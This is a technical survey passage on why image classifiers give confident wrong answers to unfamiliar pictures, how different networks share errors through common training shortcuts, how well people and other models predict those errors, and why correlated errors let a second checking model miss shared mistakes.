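Many image networks, including ResNet-50, use ReLU units. A ReLU unit outputs its input if the input is positive and zero otherwise. As long as no unit switches between these two states, every class score is a fixed weighted sum of the pixel values plus a constant. The inputs that share one pattern of states form a *linear region*, and any network has a finite number of these regions.

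Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018), in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, used these regions to prove that if we multiply almost any input by a larger and larger number α, the confidence approaches 100%. The argument has three steps:

1. Multiplying every pixel value by α moves the input along a straight line away from an all-black image. Linear regions are convex, so a straight line that leaves one never re-enters it. Since there are finitely many regions, the input eventually stays in a single one.
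2. In that last region, the score of class k is α·sₖ + aₖ, where sₖ and aₖ no longer change.
3. The class with the largest slope sₖ pulls ahead of every other class by an amount that grows with α. Softmax depends only on the differences between scores, so the probability of this class approaches 100%.

Suppose two classes have scores 2α + 1 and 1.5α + 3 in the last region. The first score exceeds the second by 0.5α − 2, so the first class's probability is 50% at α = 4, 95% at α = 10 and 99.97% at α = 20.

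The theorem assumes that no two classes have identical weights within a region, because their scores would then not move further apart as α grows. Hein and colleagues consider this a very weak condition. They also point out that correcting the finished scores doesn't help. Dividing all the scores by a constant before the softmax, a common remedy for overconfidence, only means that α has to be larger to reach the same confidence. By contrast, a radial basis function network, whose scores depend on the distance to the training examples, gives all classes nearly equal probability far from those examples.

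The researchers say that the theorem doesn't directly apply to images, because pixels have a maximum brightness and so no photograph can be scaled without limit. They still tested scaling on random noise. The median factor needed for 99.9% confidence was 1.5 for a network trained on handwritten digits and 8.1 for one trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. When they cut the excessive pixel values back to the maximum to make the images valid again, at least 98.7% of the images still got more than 95% confidence. But with a factor of 8.1, about 88% of the pixel values end up at the maximum and the image is almost entirely white, so this result is more relevant to overexposed photographs than to ordinary photographs of unfamiliar things.

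Newer designs may not have this unlimited growth. Vision transformers use layer normalisation, which rescales the features of each input to a standard size. *Just One Layer Norm Guarantees Stable Extrapolation* (Ziomek, Whittle and Osborne, 2025) proves a result for infinitely wide networks trained to convergence with squared error. A single normalisation layer keeps their expected output bounded however far the input is from the training data, whereas networks without one can produce arbitrarily large outputs. In the paper's experiments with small networks, the outputs of those without normalisation continued the trend at the edge of the training data, while the outputs of those with it soon levelled off.

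But a bounded score can still mean high confidence. With 1,000 classes, a lead of 14 over every other score is enough for 99.9% confidence. The guarantee also depends on how training normally proceeds, since Ziomek and colleagues show that some networks with layer normalisation can fit their training data as well as possible and still have outputs that grow without limit.

### A drift toward the best constant guess

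Kang, Setlur and colleagues (2023), in *Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably*, report nearly the opposite behaviour. As inputs get stranger, a network's output tends to approach the best answer it could give without using the input at all. The paper calls this the *optimal constant solution*. It is the single value f that minimises

(1/N) Σ L(f, yᵢ),

where the yᵢ are the N training labels and L is the loss, the penalty that training tries to reduce. For an ordinary classifier, the solution is the frequency of each class in the training data. With 200 equally common classes, every class gets 0.5%. For a network that predicts a number, such as a person's age, and trains on squared error, it is the average of the training values.

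The constant guess is cautious only if the classes are reasonably balanced. If 99% of the pictures used to train a factory inspection system show sound parts, the best constant guess is "sound" with 99% probability. Networks trained on those pictures that fall back on this guess for an unfamiliar defect would all make the same confident error. ImageNet-1K has about the same number of photographs for each class, so class imbalance can't explain the errors on ImageNet-O.

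Kang and colleagues tested the idea on eight datasets, including ImageNet photographs, skin lesions, faces and product reviews. To measure how strange a test set was, they trained a simple classifier to tell it apart from the training data. A score of 0.5 meant the two were indistinguishable, and 1 meant the classifier separated them perfectly. As the score rose, the network's outputs got closer to the constant guess. This held for three loss functions and for both convolutional networks and a transformer that reads text.

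They explain the drift by what happens inside the network. Each layer multiplies the features it receives by its weights and adds constants called biases. After training, the weights respond strongly to only a narrow range of feature combinations. The features of a strange image partly fall outside that range, so the products are smaller and tend to shrink further with each layer. By the end, the biases largely determine the output. When the researchers set the features in a late layer to zero, so that only the later biases mattered, the output closely matched the best constant guess.

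The effect on confidence can be large. In the earlier example, a picture scored 10 for one class, 5 for another and 0 for the remaining 998, which gave a confidence of 95%. If the features feeding the last layer were half as strong, and we ignore the biases, the top two scores would be 5 and 2.5 and the confidence would be 13%.

Most of these internal measurements come from small networks that classify digits or CIFAR-10 images, tested on rotated or noisy images. The trends were the same in a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet and tested on sketches and artistic renditions. They were also similar with and without normalisation layers.

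The researchers describe two exceptions. One is a set of digits altered by an attacker, which were easy to distinguish from the training digits but produced stronger features than the originals and outputs further from the constant guess. The other is a network that estimates age from face photographs. Blurring the photographs moved its estimates toward the constant guess, but adding scattered noisy pixels strengthened the features and raised the estimated ages. The researchers suspect that the network had learned to use uneven texture as a sign of wrinkles. If so, the noise resembled something familiar to the network, even though it would look strange to a person.

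They also used the drift to make a system abstain on doubtful cases. The network learned to predict a reward for each possible action: 1 for naming the right class, −4 for naming a wrong one and 0 for abstaining. With ten classes, the best constant prediction is 0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × (−4) = −3.5 for naming any class and 0 for abstaining, so a network that drifts back to this prediction will abstain. The network abstained more often as the images got noisier, while an ordinary classifier with the same options almost never did. This safeguard depends on the signal fading, so it would probably fail on images that keep the network's confidence high.

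### When an unfamiliar object produces familiar features

The two results are compatible because the theorem concerns inputs scaled far beyond anything a camera can produce, while the experiments measure average behaviour on real or moderately distorted data. An average can fall while confidence stays high on some images, and Hendrycks and colleagues filtered for such images when they built ImageNet-O. In addition, nearly all the test sets that Kang and colleagues used show known classes in a new style. The test sets closest to ImageNet-O contain new subtypes of known broad classes, so a right answer still exists.

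These results may fit together because some unfamiliar objects share enough features with a known class to keep the signal strong. For ImageNet-O this is an inference, since none of these studies measured the strength of the internal features on its images. The MaxLogit results imply high top scores, which are consistent with this explanation but don't show which features produce them.

Hein and colleagues' digit network had an average confidence of 99% on new digits, 82% on handwritten letters, 65% on pictures of clothing and 49% on greyscale photographs of objects. Letters share strokes with digits, and some, such as O, are hard to tell from digits. Confidence fell as the images had less in common with digits, which supports the idea of a drift toward a constant guess.

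A second experiment in the same paper separates the two sources of confidence. The researchers altered each noise image to make the network as confident as possible, then trained the network to give all classes equal probability on it. For CIFAR-10, this reduced average confidence on ordinary noise from 83% to 10%, the lowest possible value with ten classes. Confidence fell from 80% to 26% on photographs of house numbers, but stayed at 76% on photographs of other objects from CIFAR-100. Training for low confidence on noise therefore also lowered confidence on some unfamiliar photographs, but not on those that most resemble the training pictures.

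*Understanding Softmax Confidence and Uncertainty* (Pearce, Brintrup and Zhu, 2021) reaches a similar conclusion by comparing two detectors. Softmax confidence flags an image only if its features lie close to a boundary between classes, while a density estimate flags any image whose features lie outside the clusters formed by the training images. If only the density estimate flags an image, softmax has extrapolated badly. If both miss it, its features overlap with those of known classes. On common benchmarks, overlap was the bigger problem. Pretrained networks had less overlap.

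Dietterich and Guyer (2022) argue in *The Familiarity Hypothesis* that methods that use class scores to detect unfamiliar images respond mainly to the absence of familiar features, not to the presence of new ones. In a network trained on six CIFAR-10 classes, images of those classes strongly activated about ten features on average, compared with about six for images of the other four classes.

They then trained a network on eight kinds of object, including birds, boats and dogs, and showed it 857 photographs of seven other kinds, including cats, cars and sofas. By blurring the main object in photographs of known classes, they identified the features that depended on it. Nearly all the variation in how novel the new photographs appeared came from object features that count in favour of a known class. These features were weaker than usual in the photographs that appeared most novel, but in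 those that appeared least novel they were stronger than in an average photograph of the known class. This is the closest direct evidence that a new object can keep the signal strong, although the network knew only eight kinds of object and the researchers didn't select the photographs for high confidence.

*From Coarse to Fine Grained Open Set Recognition* (2024) calls the tendency to confidently mistake new things for known ones with a similar meaning a "familiarity trap". Networks often label the Galápagos fur seal "sea lion", which fits this description. A photosphere isn't close to a jellyfish in meaning, so the overlap between them would have to be in colour, texture or outline.

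The training classes affect how often such overlaps occur. Dietterich and Guyer trained one architecture on either ten CIFAR-100 classes or those ten plus 80 others. They then used the model's highest score among the original ten to detect images from ten further classes it had never seen. The extra training classes raised the AUROC from 76% to 89%. Many features also became more specialised, responding to a smaller share of the images.

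Some information about what is new may be lost only in the last layer. According to *COSTARR* (Rabinowitz, Cruz and colleagues, 2025), training leaves small weights there that help to separate the known classes but also suppress this information. The paper's detector, which uses the features from before and after these weights are applied, outperformed earlier methods. This explanation fits the finding that transformers can distinguish fur seals from sea lions if their list of classes includes both.

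### Shortcuts in the training pictures

A feature that misleads one network could mislead many if it comes from the training data. *Shortcut learning* means relying on a clue that predicts the label in the training pictures but isn't part of the object. If hummingbirds often appear next to feeders and no other class does, a feeder is a useful clue that a picture shows a hummingbird. Training rewards the network for using this clue, and a test set drawn from the same source won't reveal the mistake.

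Hendrycks and colleagues noticed the hummingbird mistake while browsing candidates for their benchmarks. *Spurious Features Everywhere* (Neuhaus, Augustin and colleagues, 2022) traced it to the training data. A feeder is visible in about 15% of ImageNet's hummingbird training photographs, and another 15% show part of one.

To find such clues systematically, they split each class score of a ResNet-50 into components that vary from picture to picture. For each important component, they started from a plain grey image and changed it to increase the component as much as possible. If the resulting image showed a feeder and no bird, and the training photographs with the highest values for that component also showed feeders, a person marked the component as spurious. Screening all thousand classes took about 13 hours. After a second person checked the results, 322 spurious features remained in 233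 classes.

The researchers then searched for photographs that contain the clue but not the object. They found pictures of feeders without hummingbirds, graffiti without freight cars and eucalyptus without koalas that four networks of different designs all classified as the missing object. Two of the pictures show bees on the feeder, and the networks still chose "hummingbird" even though "bee" is also an ImageNet class.

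Here the networks gave the same wrong label to unaltered photographs, most of which show no known class. These cases are therefore closer to ImageNet-O than the synthetic pictures and pixel attacks discussed earlier are. The researchers kept only pictures on which all four networks agreed, so the results don't give a rate of agreement. But such errors weren't rare among the most likely candidates. For each of three classes, between 77 and 179 of the 625 top-ranked pictures met the criteria.

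Neuhaus and colleagues also built a larger test with 75 pictures for each of 100 spurious features, for which only two of the four networks had to agree. They measured, for example, how well a network's probability for "hummingbird" separates photographs of hummingbirds from pictures of feeders. A network that did not rely on the spurious feature would score 100%. This table gives the average scores for two network designs, each with and without pretraining on ImageNet-21K.

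| Network | ImageNet-1K only | ImageNet-21K first |
|---|---|---|
| ConvNeXt-L (convolutional) | 80.3% | 91.0% |
| ViT-B (transformer) | 85.0% | 91.7% |

The extra data made a difference of 7 to 11 points, while the designs differed by at most 5. The first column may exaggerate the weakness of ConvNeXt-L, because a smaller ConvNeXt was one of the four networks used to choose the pictures. The extra data also helped rather directly, since bird feeders and eucalyptus are classes in ImageNet-21K. Some clues, such as the American flag for "flagpole", still misled the pretrained networks. Networks pretrained on other large collections did no better.

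The best evidence that the networks share the clue, and not just the error, is that removing its effect on their scores improves their results. Cutting the spurious components out of the ResNet-50's scores raised its result from 63.0% to 76.3% and lowered its ordinary accuracy by 0.6 points. The researchers then used the training photographs to locate the matching components in networks published by other groups and removed those too, without retraining. Every network in their main comparison that sorts images into the ImageNet-1K classes improved, though usually by less than three points.

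### One design trained on two kinds of picture

If networks make the same errors because they learn the same shortcuts, changing the training pictures should make their errors differ more than changing the design does. *Partial success in closing the gap between human and machine vision* (Geirhos, Narayanappa and colleagues, 2021) tested this by comparing an ordinary ResNet-50 with a VGG-16, an older convolutional design trained on the same photographs, and with another ResNet-50 trained on Stylized-ImageNet. Stylized-ImageNet consists of photographs repainted in the style of paintings, which removes the original texture but keeps the shapes.

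A second prediction was that a vision transformer should make much the same errors as a ResNet-50, because both are flexible enough to learn whatever shortcuts are in the data. BagNet-9's errors should differ more, because it classifies an image from tiny patches and ignores how they are arranged. The table gives each network's error consistency (kappa) with the ordinary ResNet-50.

| Compared with ResNet-50 | Sketches | Stylised | Edges | Silhouettes | Cue conflict |
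|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16 | 0.74 | 0.56 | 0.68 | 0.71 | 0.59 |
| ResNet-50, stylised training | 0.44 | 0.09 | 0.10 | 0.67 | 0.27 |
| Vision transformer (ViT-S) | 0.67 | 0.43 | 0.41 | 0.68 | 0.48 |
| BagNet-9 | 0.31 | 0.17 | 0.32 | 0.14 | 0.44 |

In all five tests, the two different designs with the same training data were more alike than the two ResNet-50s with different data. The gap on silhouettes is only 0.04, which means little with 160 images. Silhouettes have no texture, so a network that normally relies on texture has to use the outline, which may be why the two ResNet-50s fail on the same silhouettes.

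Some of the other gaps are probably too large. Kappa falls when two networks differ in accuracy, and a network trained on stylised pictures should be much better at recognising them. The value of 0.09 in the stylised column may therefore reflect the networks' different accuracies as much as the different features they use. *Quantifying Uncertainty in Error Consistency* (2025) discusses this problem and a proposal to rescale kappa between the lowest and highest values that the two accuracies allow. The ResNet-50 comparison doesn't use this rescaling.

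The prediction about flexibility also held, with one clear exception. On the cue-conflict images, BagNet-9 was almost as consistent with ResNet-50 as the transformer was (0.44 versus 0.48). Geirhos and colleagues suggest that BagNet-9 may be flexible enough to learn a similar rule for these images, but acknowledge that their hypothesis could be wrong. The exception may fit the hypothesis, because small patches contain plenty of texture and an ordinary ResNet-50 mostly labels cue-conflict images by texture, so both models can use the same shortcut. On the edge images, the gap between BagNet-9 and the transformer is only 0.09, which could easily be chance with 160 images.

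These results also help explain why, in the experiments of Meding and colleagues, kappa stayed around 0.7 even when two networks trained on different samples of ImageNet. Samples collected in the same way show the same kinds of birds next to feeders, so the networks would need training pictures with different clues to make different errors.

### Architecture and training objective

Architecture clearly has some influence. The transformer was less consistent with ResNet-50 than VGG-16 was in every test, and BagNet-9 was less consistent still. But designs flexible enough to reach high accuracy seem to make many of the same errors.

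*Ten Architectures, One Error* (2026) compares ten model designs for labeling every pixel of a hyperspectral image, which records many wavelengths of light at each pixel. All ten were trained on the same data. The best and worst differed by 17 points of macro-F1, about eleven times the variation between repeated runs. Yet the ten designs' errors overlapped heavily, and those of the four best overlapped more than average. In one run, all ten mislabeled the same 1,779 pixels, nearly all from two classes.

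That study held the training data fixed, so it can't show that the data caused the overlap. The two classes might look alike in the wavelengths recorded, in which case no training set would teach a network to separate them. The study does show that changing a network's design is an unreliable way to get different errors.

*Hidden Clones* (2026) seems to treat the model's family as more important. It examines 17 vision-language models, which take pictures and text as input, and finds that errors correlate more strongly within a family than between families. A clustering program partly reconstructed the families from the errors alone. But models in a family usually share training data and methods as well as a design, so the result doesn't show which of these causes the correlation.

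The same study estimates that the 17 models are equivalent to 2.86 independent ones, on a scale from 1 if all the models were identical to 17 if they were unrelated. A single common pattern accounts for 58% of the variation in errors. Part of that pattern may just reflect that some items are hard for every model, as Meding and colleagues found for ImageNet.

The training objective, meaning what the network is rewarded for, has mattered less than one might expect. Geirhos and colleagues tested 52 models, including eight self-supervised ones, which learn by comparing pictures without labels. On sketches, most of the models made very similar errors, whatever their objective or design. One self-supervised method, SimCLR, handled some distortions unusually well, but this advantage came from its training pictures rather than its objective, since ordinary supervised networks did just as well when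 their training pictures had the same crops, colour changes and blur.

CLIP and some other models trained on hundreds of millions of pictures made errors on sketches that were closer to people's errors than to those of standard networks. CLIP differs from those networks in its data, its objective and its design, so the researchers tried to isolate the cause. A ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet photographs with CLIP's labels instead of the official ones was no more robust. One trained with CLIP's objective did very poorly on distorted images. The researchers found that the effect of the objective depended on the model's design.

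*Not Too Generative, Not Too Discriminative* (2026) varies the training objective more cleanly. It compares 11 models trained on ImageNet, ranging in equal steps from purely discriminative to purely generative training. The models most like people lie between the two extremes, so the objective can change which errors a network makes even when the dataset stays the same. But the study compares each model with people, so it doesn't show whether two models with different objectives could be used to detect each other's errors.

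The evidence is strongest for the training pictures as a cause of shared errors, but nearly all of it comes from known objects in unusual styles. The main exception is the feeder pictures, and there the researchers selected for agreement. The Places365 experiment is inconclusive because its network also trained on ImageNet-1K. A better-controlled test would train two networks of the same design on separate picture collections with the same thousand classes, with one collection photographed against different backgrounds. It would then compare the networks' labels and confidence on the clean ImageNet-O images.

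## Predicting errors before deployment, by people and by other models

If many networks learn the same shortcuts from the same photographs, people might be able to predict their errors. For example, an engineer who had noticed the feeders in ImageNet's hummingbird photographs might have foreseen the errors on empty feeders. Psychologists have tested how well people predict such errors, and machine-learning researchers have tried using other networks to predict them.

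### Guessing the machine's label

In *Humans can decipher adversarial images*, Zhou and Firestone (2019) ran eight online experiments, seven with 200 people each and one with 400. They used five sets of pictures other researchers had made to fool a network: the patterns that Nguyen and colleagues evolved, the same group's pictures resembling television static, handwritten digits with altered pixels, photographs with a small altered patch in one corner, and computer-drawn 3D objects with a misleading surface texture. In most of the experiments, people saw a picture and guessed which label the network had given it.

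The table gives two measures of success. Zhou and Firestone reported the share of people who matched the machine more often than chance. Dujmović, Malhotra and Bowers (2020) used the same data to calculate how often the average person matched the machine, in *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?*

| Task | People above chance | Average match | Chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evolved pattern: machine's label or a random one | 98% | 74% | 50% |
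| Evolved pattern: machine's first or second choice | 91% | 62% | 50% |
| Evolved pattern: guess the machine's label from 48 | 88% | 10% | 2% |
| Evolved pattern: "What is this?", same 48 labels | 90% | 10% | 2% |
| Static: find the picture for a label among eight | 81% | 29% | 12.5% |
| Altered digit: pick one of nine other digits | 89% | 16% | 11% |
| Photograph with a patch: machine's label or a random one | 87% | 73% | 50% |
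| 3D object: machine's label or a random one | 83% | 60% | 50% |

When people guessed from 48 labels, 88% of them beat chance, but the average person matched the machine on only about 5 of the 48 pictures. Anyone with at least two matches counted as beating chance, and so did half of the people with exactly one. Dujmović and colleagues calculate that 45% of blindfolded people would pass this test. None of the 335 people in the two 48-label experiments matched the machine on as many as half the pictures.

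A match rate of 10% is still about five times chance, so people were detecting something in the images. Dujmović and colleagues think it was mostly superficial features such as colour and curvature. In their own first experiment, people chose among four labels for each of ten of the evolved patterns, which the network had classified with more than 99% confidence across a thousand labels. One pattern was a bright orange curve that the network labelled "volcano", and the alternatives were "lighter", "missile" and "table lamp", which can all show a similar curve. With alternatives like these, people chose the network's label 28.5% of the time, against a chance level of 25%. With random alternatives, they chose it 49.8% of the time.

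The choice of pictures also mattered. Nguyen and colleagues had evolved several patterns for each class, and the network was equally confident on all the patterns used. When Dujmović and colleagues showed people the pattern that looked least like its class, people agreed with the network less often than they would have by chance, even with random alternatives. The researchers also generated new static pictures to fool AlexNet and ResNet-18, and people did no better than chance on any of them.

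Dujmović and colleagues deliberately chose hard labels and hard pictures, so the 28.5% depends on design choices as much as the 74% did. Neither figure measures how well people would do on a picture that had not been specially chosen.

### Pictures that fool ten networks but not people

In another experiment, Dujmović and colleagues chose 20 of 10,000 evolved pictures. At least nine of ten networks had given each one the same label with high confidence, and any two of the networks agreed on the label more than 90% of the time. People who chose between that label and three plausible alternatives picked it slightly less often than chance. The alternatives came from what other people had said the pictures looked like, which helps explain the below-chance result. The researchers had also removed any picture that resembled its class. Even so, people mostly couldn't anticipate these confident errors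 that the networks shared.

With random alternatives, people again did well above chance on those 20 pictures. This result doesn't rule out the "knowable noise" conjecture in the preprint of Zhou and Firestone (2018), which holds that if an attack produces visible noise and also fools other accurate networks, people will tend to see a resemblance to the wrong class. People may well see this resemblance, but they see about as much resemblance to several other classes.

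Firestone was one of the reviewers of the critique by Dujmović and colleagues for the journal eLife. Zhou and Firestone had already tried to answer some of the objections in their original paper. Their experiment with the machine's second choice was meant to rule out superficial matching. Dujmović and colleagues reply that the second choice need not be a hard alternative for a person, because the network had put nearly all its confidence in the first. Zhou and Firestone also argued that people may miss some alterations only because their eyes can't resolve them. Dujmović and colleagues answer that the same program produced both readable and unreadable patterns, and that some attacks only change an object's colour or pose, which anyone can see.

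*Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception* (Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues, 2023) reports that faint alterations designed to mislead networks also affect people, which suggests some overlap between human and machine perception. But the effect on people is slight, and it doesn't show that they could predict a network's answer.

### Why choosing a label is easier than foreseeing an error

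Suppose a person can tell that a pattern looks like one of 20 classes out of the thousand, but has no idea which. If they must choose between the machine's label and a random one, the random label will be outside those 20 about 98% of the time, so they will be right about 99% of the time. If they must choose between the machine's label and three others from the 20, they will be right 25% of the time. If they must choose from all thousand labels, they will be right 5% of the time. Their accuracy changes with the options offered, even though they know the same amount in each case.

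Zhou and Firestone concede that people probably couldn't name the machine's class easily without some idea of the options. The participants were also helped by having the picture in front of them and by being told that the machine had given a surprising answer. Someone preparing a classifier for use would have to think of the picture, suspect that it would cause an error, and then guess the label. None of the eight experiments tested the first two steps or used an unaltered photograph like the photosphere that a network labelled "jellyfish".

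Practice might help, since people got better over the eight trials with static pictures. But the same eight pictures stayed available throughout, so people may just have ruled out the ones they had already used. Access to the network probably helps more. Neuhaus and colleagues found their misleading feeder photographs by first looking at what drove a network's class scores.

### Estimating an error rate without labels

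Comparing two networks' answers doesn't require knowing the right ones. Baek, Jiang and colleagues (2022), in *Agreement-on-the-Line*, used this to estimate how accurate networks are on new data. Their data show known classes under changed conditions, such as fog or a fresh collection of photographs, so every image has a right answer. (They call these images out-of-distribution, in the broader sense of the term.)

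For many pairs of networks, they measured agreement, the share of images to which both give the same label, on the ordinary test images and again on the new ones. They then rescaled the percentages with the probit function Φ⁻¹, the inverse of the bell curve's cumulative distribution. On most datasets, the points for the different pairs fell close to a straight line, and the accuracies of the individual networks fell close to nearly the same line. A tester can therefore fit the line using agreement alone, which needs no labels, and use its slope a and intercept b to estimate accuracy:

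Φ⁻¹(accuracy on new images) = a · Φ⁻¹(accuracy on ordinary images) + b

For ImageNetV2, a re-creation of ImageNet's test set with new photographs, a was 0.972 and b was −0.274. A network with 75% accuracy on the ordinary images has a probit value of 0.674. The formula gives 0.972 × 0.674 − 0.274 = 0.38, which converts back to an accuracy of 65%. The line through the networks' real accuracies gives 63%, so the estimate is 2 percentage points too high.

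A refined version of the method also uses each network's own agreement with the others. On the eight datasets where the relationship held, the refined version's average error ranged from 0.3 to 3.9 points. Treating the agreement rate as the accuracy was less reliable. On ImageNetV2, that approach had an average error of 6.7 points, compared with 2.1 for the refined version.

The relationship broke down on images of cancer tissue and on pictures from wildlife cameras, where the estimates were off by about 5 points. Agreement didn't follow a line on those datasets either, so a tester would have had some warning without labels. The relationship also seems to be specific to neural networks. For older methods such as random forests, accuracy followed the same line as for networks, but agreement followed a different one, and Baek and colleagues don't know why.

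The method predicts a rate. If it estimates 65% accuracy on 10,000 new photographs, the tester should expect about 3,500 errors but doesn't know which photographs they are. When two networks disagree on a photograph, at least one is wrong, but any same-label errors are hidden among the photographs on which they agree. (Using agreement as a live check on single answers is a separate matter.)

The method also cannot handle pictures that show no known class. Accuracy on ImageNet-O is zero by definition, but the networks will sometimes agree on its images, and the formula would then give an accuracy estimate above zero.

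### Predicting errors on particular photographs

Wei, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *What Paired Evaluations Reveal Under Visual Perturbations*, predicted individual errors using pictures they already had. They tested 44 classifiers on ImageNet photographs and on new shots of those photographs, taken from a screen or a print under many lighting and camera settings. They aimed to predict which photographs a classifier would get right in the original but wrong in the new shots.

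They estimated each photograph's risk by applying 18 digital distortions, such as blur and fog, to the original and averaging the probability that the classifier still gave to the right class. A lower average meant a higher risk. Under mild conditions, the riskiest fifth of the photographs accounted for 67% of the failures on screen shots and 45% on prints. The fifth with the lowest classifier confidence on the original accounted for 58% and 36%, and a random fifth would account for 20%.

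The prediction depended on the particular photograph. When the researchers swapped the scores among photographs of the same class, the AUROC for screen shots fell from about 85% to 55%, close to guessing. For the most extreme print conditions, even the unswapped scores did little better than chance.

Wei and colleagues also looked at photographs that a model got wrong from the start. For each error, they counted how many models from other families gave the same wrong label, then checked whether the original model kept that label in the new shots. When at least three quarters of the other models gave the same label, the error persisted in 61% of cases on screen shots and 19% on prints. When at most a quarter did, the figures were 27% and 6%. Other families' answers therefore give some indication of which errors will persist after a change of camera or lighting. Taking a second picture seems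 least likely to correct the errors that most models share.

The researchers note that they didn't control for the model's original confidence, so agreement between families may reveal nothing that confidence wouldn't. They also note that they count every combination of model, photograph and capture condition as a separate case, though these cases are far from independent. The 16,416 widely shared cases on screen shots come from 54 conditions, which leaves 304 combinations of model and photograph. A single error shared by three quarters of 44 models accounts for about 33 of those combinations, so the 61% probably rests on only ten or so photographs.

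Some of the "errors" may also be right answers. According to a corrected set of ImageNet labels, the original label was wrong for about 10% of the photographs compared. A widely shared answer may therefore persist because it is correct, as with the tabby cat labelled "lynx". The researchers plan to have two people review 200 of the persistent errors.

### One model's failures as tests for others

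Checking a system's answers by hand is laborious, so testers benefit from predicting which images it will get wrong before it is deployed. If models tend to misclassify the same images, testers can run a small model first and prioritize the images it misclassifies when checking the large system. This would not help if the models' errors were independent, because the large system would be no more likely to misclassify those images than any others.

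As an invented example, suppose the large system is wrong on 1% of ordinary pictures but on 30% of a shortlist of pictures that fool the small model. Checking 1,000 random pictures would reveal about 10 errors, while checking 1,000 from the shortlist would reveal about 300. Developers can use these errors to change the training data or to tell users which pictures to keep away from the system. Once people have checked the shortlist, it can be reused to test every later system. ImageNet-O is a shortlist of this kind.

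This approach misses errors that only the system under test makes. It relies on models sharing errors, which also makes a second model less useful for catching the first one's errors later.

### Mined failures expire

*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) shows how quickly such tests can become less useful. Its benchmark is for language models that accept pictures, not for classifiers with a fixed list of labels. It has 544 questions that are easy for people, such as how many mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. Between May and July 2026, the researchers wrote questions and kept only those that at least one model on a small panel got wrong at least once in four tries. The questions come in groups of four, each with an original and three close variants.

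The table shows results for some of the panel models, two other models of the previous generation and three newer ones. The last column gives the estimated chance that a model answers all four questions in a family correctly four times each, 16 right answers in all.

| Model | Relation to the panel | Right on a single try | All 16 right |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | on the panel | 84.5% | 51.7% |
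| Gemini 3.1 Pro | on the panel | 83.6% | 43.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | on the panel | 60.0% | 24.6% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | previous generation, not on it | 87.2% | 54.2% |
| Claude Opus 5 | previous generation, not on it | 81.3% | 47.3% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | newer | 93.4% | 73.7% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | newer | 96.8% | 85.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | newer | 97.8% | 92.4% |

The questions were chosen because the panel models got them wrong, so those models were bound to do badly. But GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5, which were not used to choose the questions, did about as badly as the better panel models, so the failures transferred to other models of about the same age. They transferred much less to the next generation. By November, the five best models got 96% to 98% right on a single try, so the questions are now of little use for comparing those models or finding new faults.

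The same five models still made some errors under the stricter measure, averaging 86% when all 16 answers had to be right. If every answer had the same independent 3% chance of being wrong, the average would be only about 61%, so the remaining errors must be concentrated on certain questions. These are often the same questions for different models. In one family of spatial puzzles, 15 of the 18 models in the main comparison failed the same variant, with 78 wrong answers out of 108, compared with 11 out of 324 on the family's other three questions combined.

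A tester could hardly have guessed which question a model would fail. A model that failed one question was only slightly more likely than usual to fail similar ones, so other models' results on the exact question were a better guide than the same model's results on similar questions. How hard people found a question didn't help predict failures either. Questions that all four human testers solved were, if anything, slightly harder for the models than those that three of them solved. Across 19 types of question, the ones that people found hardest tended to be the easiest for models (rank correlation −0.64). The exact figure means little, because people and models were given partly different questions, all written to make models fail. But a person who looked for a model's weak points among the things people find hard would often miss them.

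Kelly and colleagues conclude that tests like theirs need constant renewal. The models make candidates easy to find, but people still have to check them. Of 315 complete families, the researchers dropped 64 because too few people could solve the original question, and another 115 after an audit found problems such as ambiguous wording or wrong reference answers. Only 136 remained, and within about four months the best models had nearly mastered them.

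## Using a second model to catch the first one's errors

Errors that models share help testers find a system's weak points, but they make oversight harder once the system is in use. An overseer who compares two models' answers gets a warning only when the answers differ, so this check misses *false agreement*, in which both models accept the same false claim.

### How often two checkers fail together

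Suppose two checkers judge the same set of false claims. Let E₁ be 1 if the first checker accepts a claim and 0 otherwise, and define E₂ the same way for the second. The averages of E₁ and E₂ are the checkers' error rates, p₁ and p₂. The product E₁E₂ is 1 only when both checkers accept the claim, so its average is the rate of false agreement, FA.

The covariance of E₁ and E₂ is the average of their product minus the product of their averages, or FA − p₁p₂. It also equals their correlation, ρ, times their two standard deviations. A quantity that is 1 with probability p and 0 otherwise has a standard deviation of √(p(1 − p)), so

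FA = p₁·p₂ + ρ·√(p₁(1 − p₁))·√(p₂(1 − p₂))

The first term is the overlap that independent errors would produce, and the second is the extra overlap from correlation. The table applies the formula to 1,000 false claims and two checkers with error rates of 10% and 5%.

| Correlation (ρ) | Both accept | They disagree | Better checker's errors exposed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 140 | 90% |
| 0.25 | 21 | 107 | 57% |
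| 0.5 | 38 | 75 | 25% |
| 0.69 | 50 | 50 | 0% |

Each checker's accuracy is the same in every row, so an overseer can't tell from accuracy scores which row applies. The correlation can't exceed 0.69, because the better checker makes only 50 errors that the other could share. Disagreements become rarer as the correlation rises, and an overseer who tracks only their number could mistake this for an improvement.

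Two checkers that are both wrong must agree when the verdict is yes or no, but with a thousand classes they can choose different wrong labels. If two networks are both wrong on 3.8% of pictures but choose the same wrong class in only half of those cases, they falsely agree on 1.9% of pictures. On ImageNet-O, ρ and kappa are both undefined, so an overseer would need to know how often the networks' labels match and how often both networks are confident.

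### Comparing neighbours instead of labels

Deng, Xiong and Hooi (2023), in *Great Models Think Alike*, used a large general-purpose model, usually CLIP, to check an image classifier. They compared the two models' internal features instead of their labels:

1. For each test picture, rank the training pictures by how similar their features are, once in the classifier and once in the second model.
2. Score how well the two lists of closest neighbours match, giving more weight to the top of the list.
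3. Use this score to raise or lower the classifier's confidence, without changing its label.

Pictures with higher agreement scores were more likely to have the right label. The next table gives the AUROC, which measures how well the adjusted confidence separated right answers from wrong ones. The "rescaled" column is a control in which the researchers adjusted the confidence without a second model.

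| Classifier and test pictures | Confidence | Rescaled | One extra model | Two extra models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Convolutional, CIFAR-10 | 94.2% | 93.8% | 97.5% | 98.1% |
| Convolutional, distorted CIFAR-10 | 77.8% | 78.1% | 89.0% | 92.8% |
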